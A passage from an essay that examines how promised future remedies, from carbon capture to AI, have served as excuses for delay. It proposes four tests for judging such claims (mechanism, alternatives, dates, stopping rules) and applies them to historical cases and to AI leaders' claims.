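| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests | Britain completed one more nuclear plant; land use released carbon overall |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture | Partial gains from the first two; capture barely left the laboratory |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit on concentration | Carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants | Negligible |
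| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Total carbon budget | Burning plants for energy and capturing the carbon | Negligible |
| Paris, 2015 | Temperature limit | More ways to remove carbon from the air | Unproven |

Carbon capture entered climate policy models as a way to save money, and at first nobody called it the only remedy. Years of delay in cutting emissions by other means then brought the claim that it was necessary closer to the truth, and it became, in McLaren and Markusson's words, "an unavoidable component of climate action".

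Economic models encouraged reliance on future carbon removal by discounting future costs. Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions today costs 60 dollars, while removing a tonne in 40 years will cost 200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later removal counts as 28 dollars, so the cheapest path in the model postpones the cut. At 1%, it counts as 134 dollars, so cutting now is cheaper. If the removal technology never arrives, the carbon dioxide from the postponed cuts stays in the air.

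McLaren and Markusson argue that the promises made present action seem less urgent, whether or not anyone intended this. Their best evidence comes from decisions about particular plants. Companies kept building fossil-fuel power stations partly because the plants were "capture-ready", meaning that the owner could add carbon-capture equipment later.

The evidence about climate policy as a whole is weaker. The examples are mainly British, and Britain has more than halved its domestic emissions since 1990 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. It might have moved faster without the promises, but they did not prevent large cuts. The list of promises also leaves out solar panels and batteries, which were once dismissed as fantasies but are now cheap. Political reluctance also predates any real role for carbon capture in climate policy. President George H. W. Bush had already told the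 Rio summit that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. Politicians who already don't want to act may welcome a promise that has no effect on their willingness.

McLaren and Markusson call the relationship "co-evolution", which allows for influence in both directions but makes it hard to say how much delay the promises caused. Experiments on public attitudes don't settle this either, because their results are mixed. A better test would compare countries whose plans relied heavily on carbon capture with similar countries whose plans did not. Until someone does that, it is fair to say that promises have served as excuses for some specific delays, but not that they are a main reason emissions stayed high. Schmidt's bet on AI could become another row in the table, or it could deliver, as solar panels did.

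### Four tests

Three famous cases cannot show how often such arguments are right. People remember synthetic fertiliser because it worked and the bomb because of Hiroshima, but they forget most of the promised remedies that came to nothing. Even if the three were a random sample with one clear success, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. To find a base rate, a researcher would have to collect every such claim from, say, a century of presidential addresses to the British Association before checking what happened. Crookes's claim would still be hard to score, because the result depends on whether it is judged as of 1931 or today.

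The cases are more useful for suggesting what to ask at the start:

1. Does the speaker specify a mechanism, with figures that other people can check?
2. Has anyone shown that the alternatives, including combinations of them, would fall short?
3. Is there a date by which outsiders can judge the result?
4. Is there a rule for stopping if the original reason lapses?

Crookes did well on the first and third tests. His figures were explicit enough for a reader to catch the error about Niagara, and because he gave a date, Davis could show that he was wrong. He had no stopping rule, but he was asking for little more than research, so a mistake would have done little harm. Frisch and Peierls gave a mechanism and listed signs of a German programme to look for, but nobody treated the absence of those signs as a reason to stop. Carbon capture shows that passing the first test doesn't guarantee success,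 since its mechanism worked but it was not widely adopted.

The AI version of the argument best explains how its remedy would work in the case of medicine, where a developer can point to a protein that binds its target and describe the remaining steps to a drug. On climate, Hassabis mentions a perfect battery but not how to make it, and Huang doesn't name a particular remedy. Nobody can fully describe an invention before it exists, but Crookes still gave a price per ton for the remedy he proposed.

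None of the prominent speakers who make this argument for AI has compared the alternatives as thoroughly as William Crookes did when he reviewed guano, clover and sewage as sources of nitrogen. Hassabis has made a start by expressing doubts about collective action. The argument about saving lives depends least on such a comparison, since it rests on the harm caused by delay.

Few of these claims come with dates, either. Google's claim that AI could cut emissions by 5 to 10% can be checked in 2030. Amodei's claim of a century of progress in a decade can also be tested, but the decade starts only when sufficiently powerful AI exists. Schmidt has given no date for his company's move from gas to clean power.

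Stopping rules matter most for the argument about rivalry, which closely resembles the argument for building the atomic bomb, although Chinese companies really are building advanced AI. Officials who want to build quickly because of China could still say now what would change their minds, such as learning that Chinese developers had fallen several years behind or that China had accepted inspections. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That is a kind of stopping rule, but it lets the company decide when the condition is met. An outside body could make that judgement more credibly, but governments would have to give it that power before the companies and the military came to depend on the work continuing.
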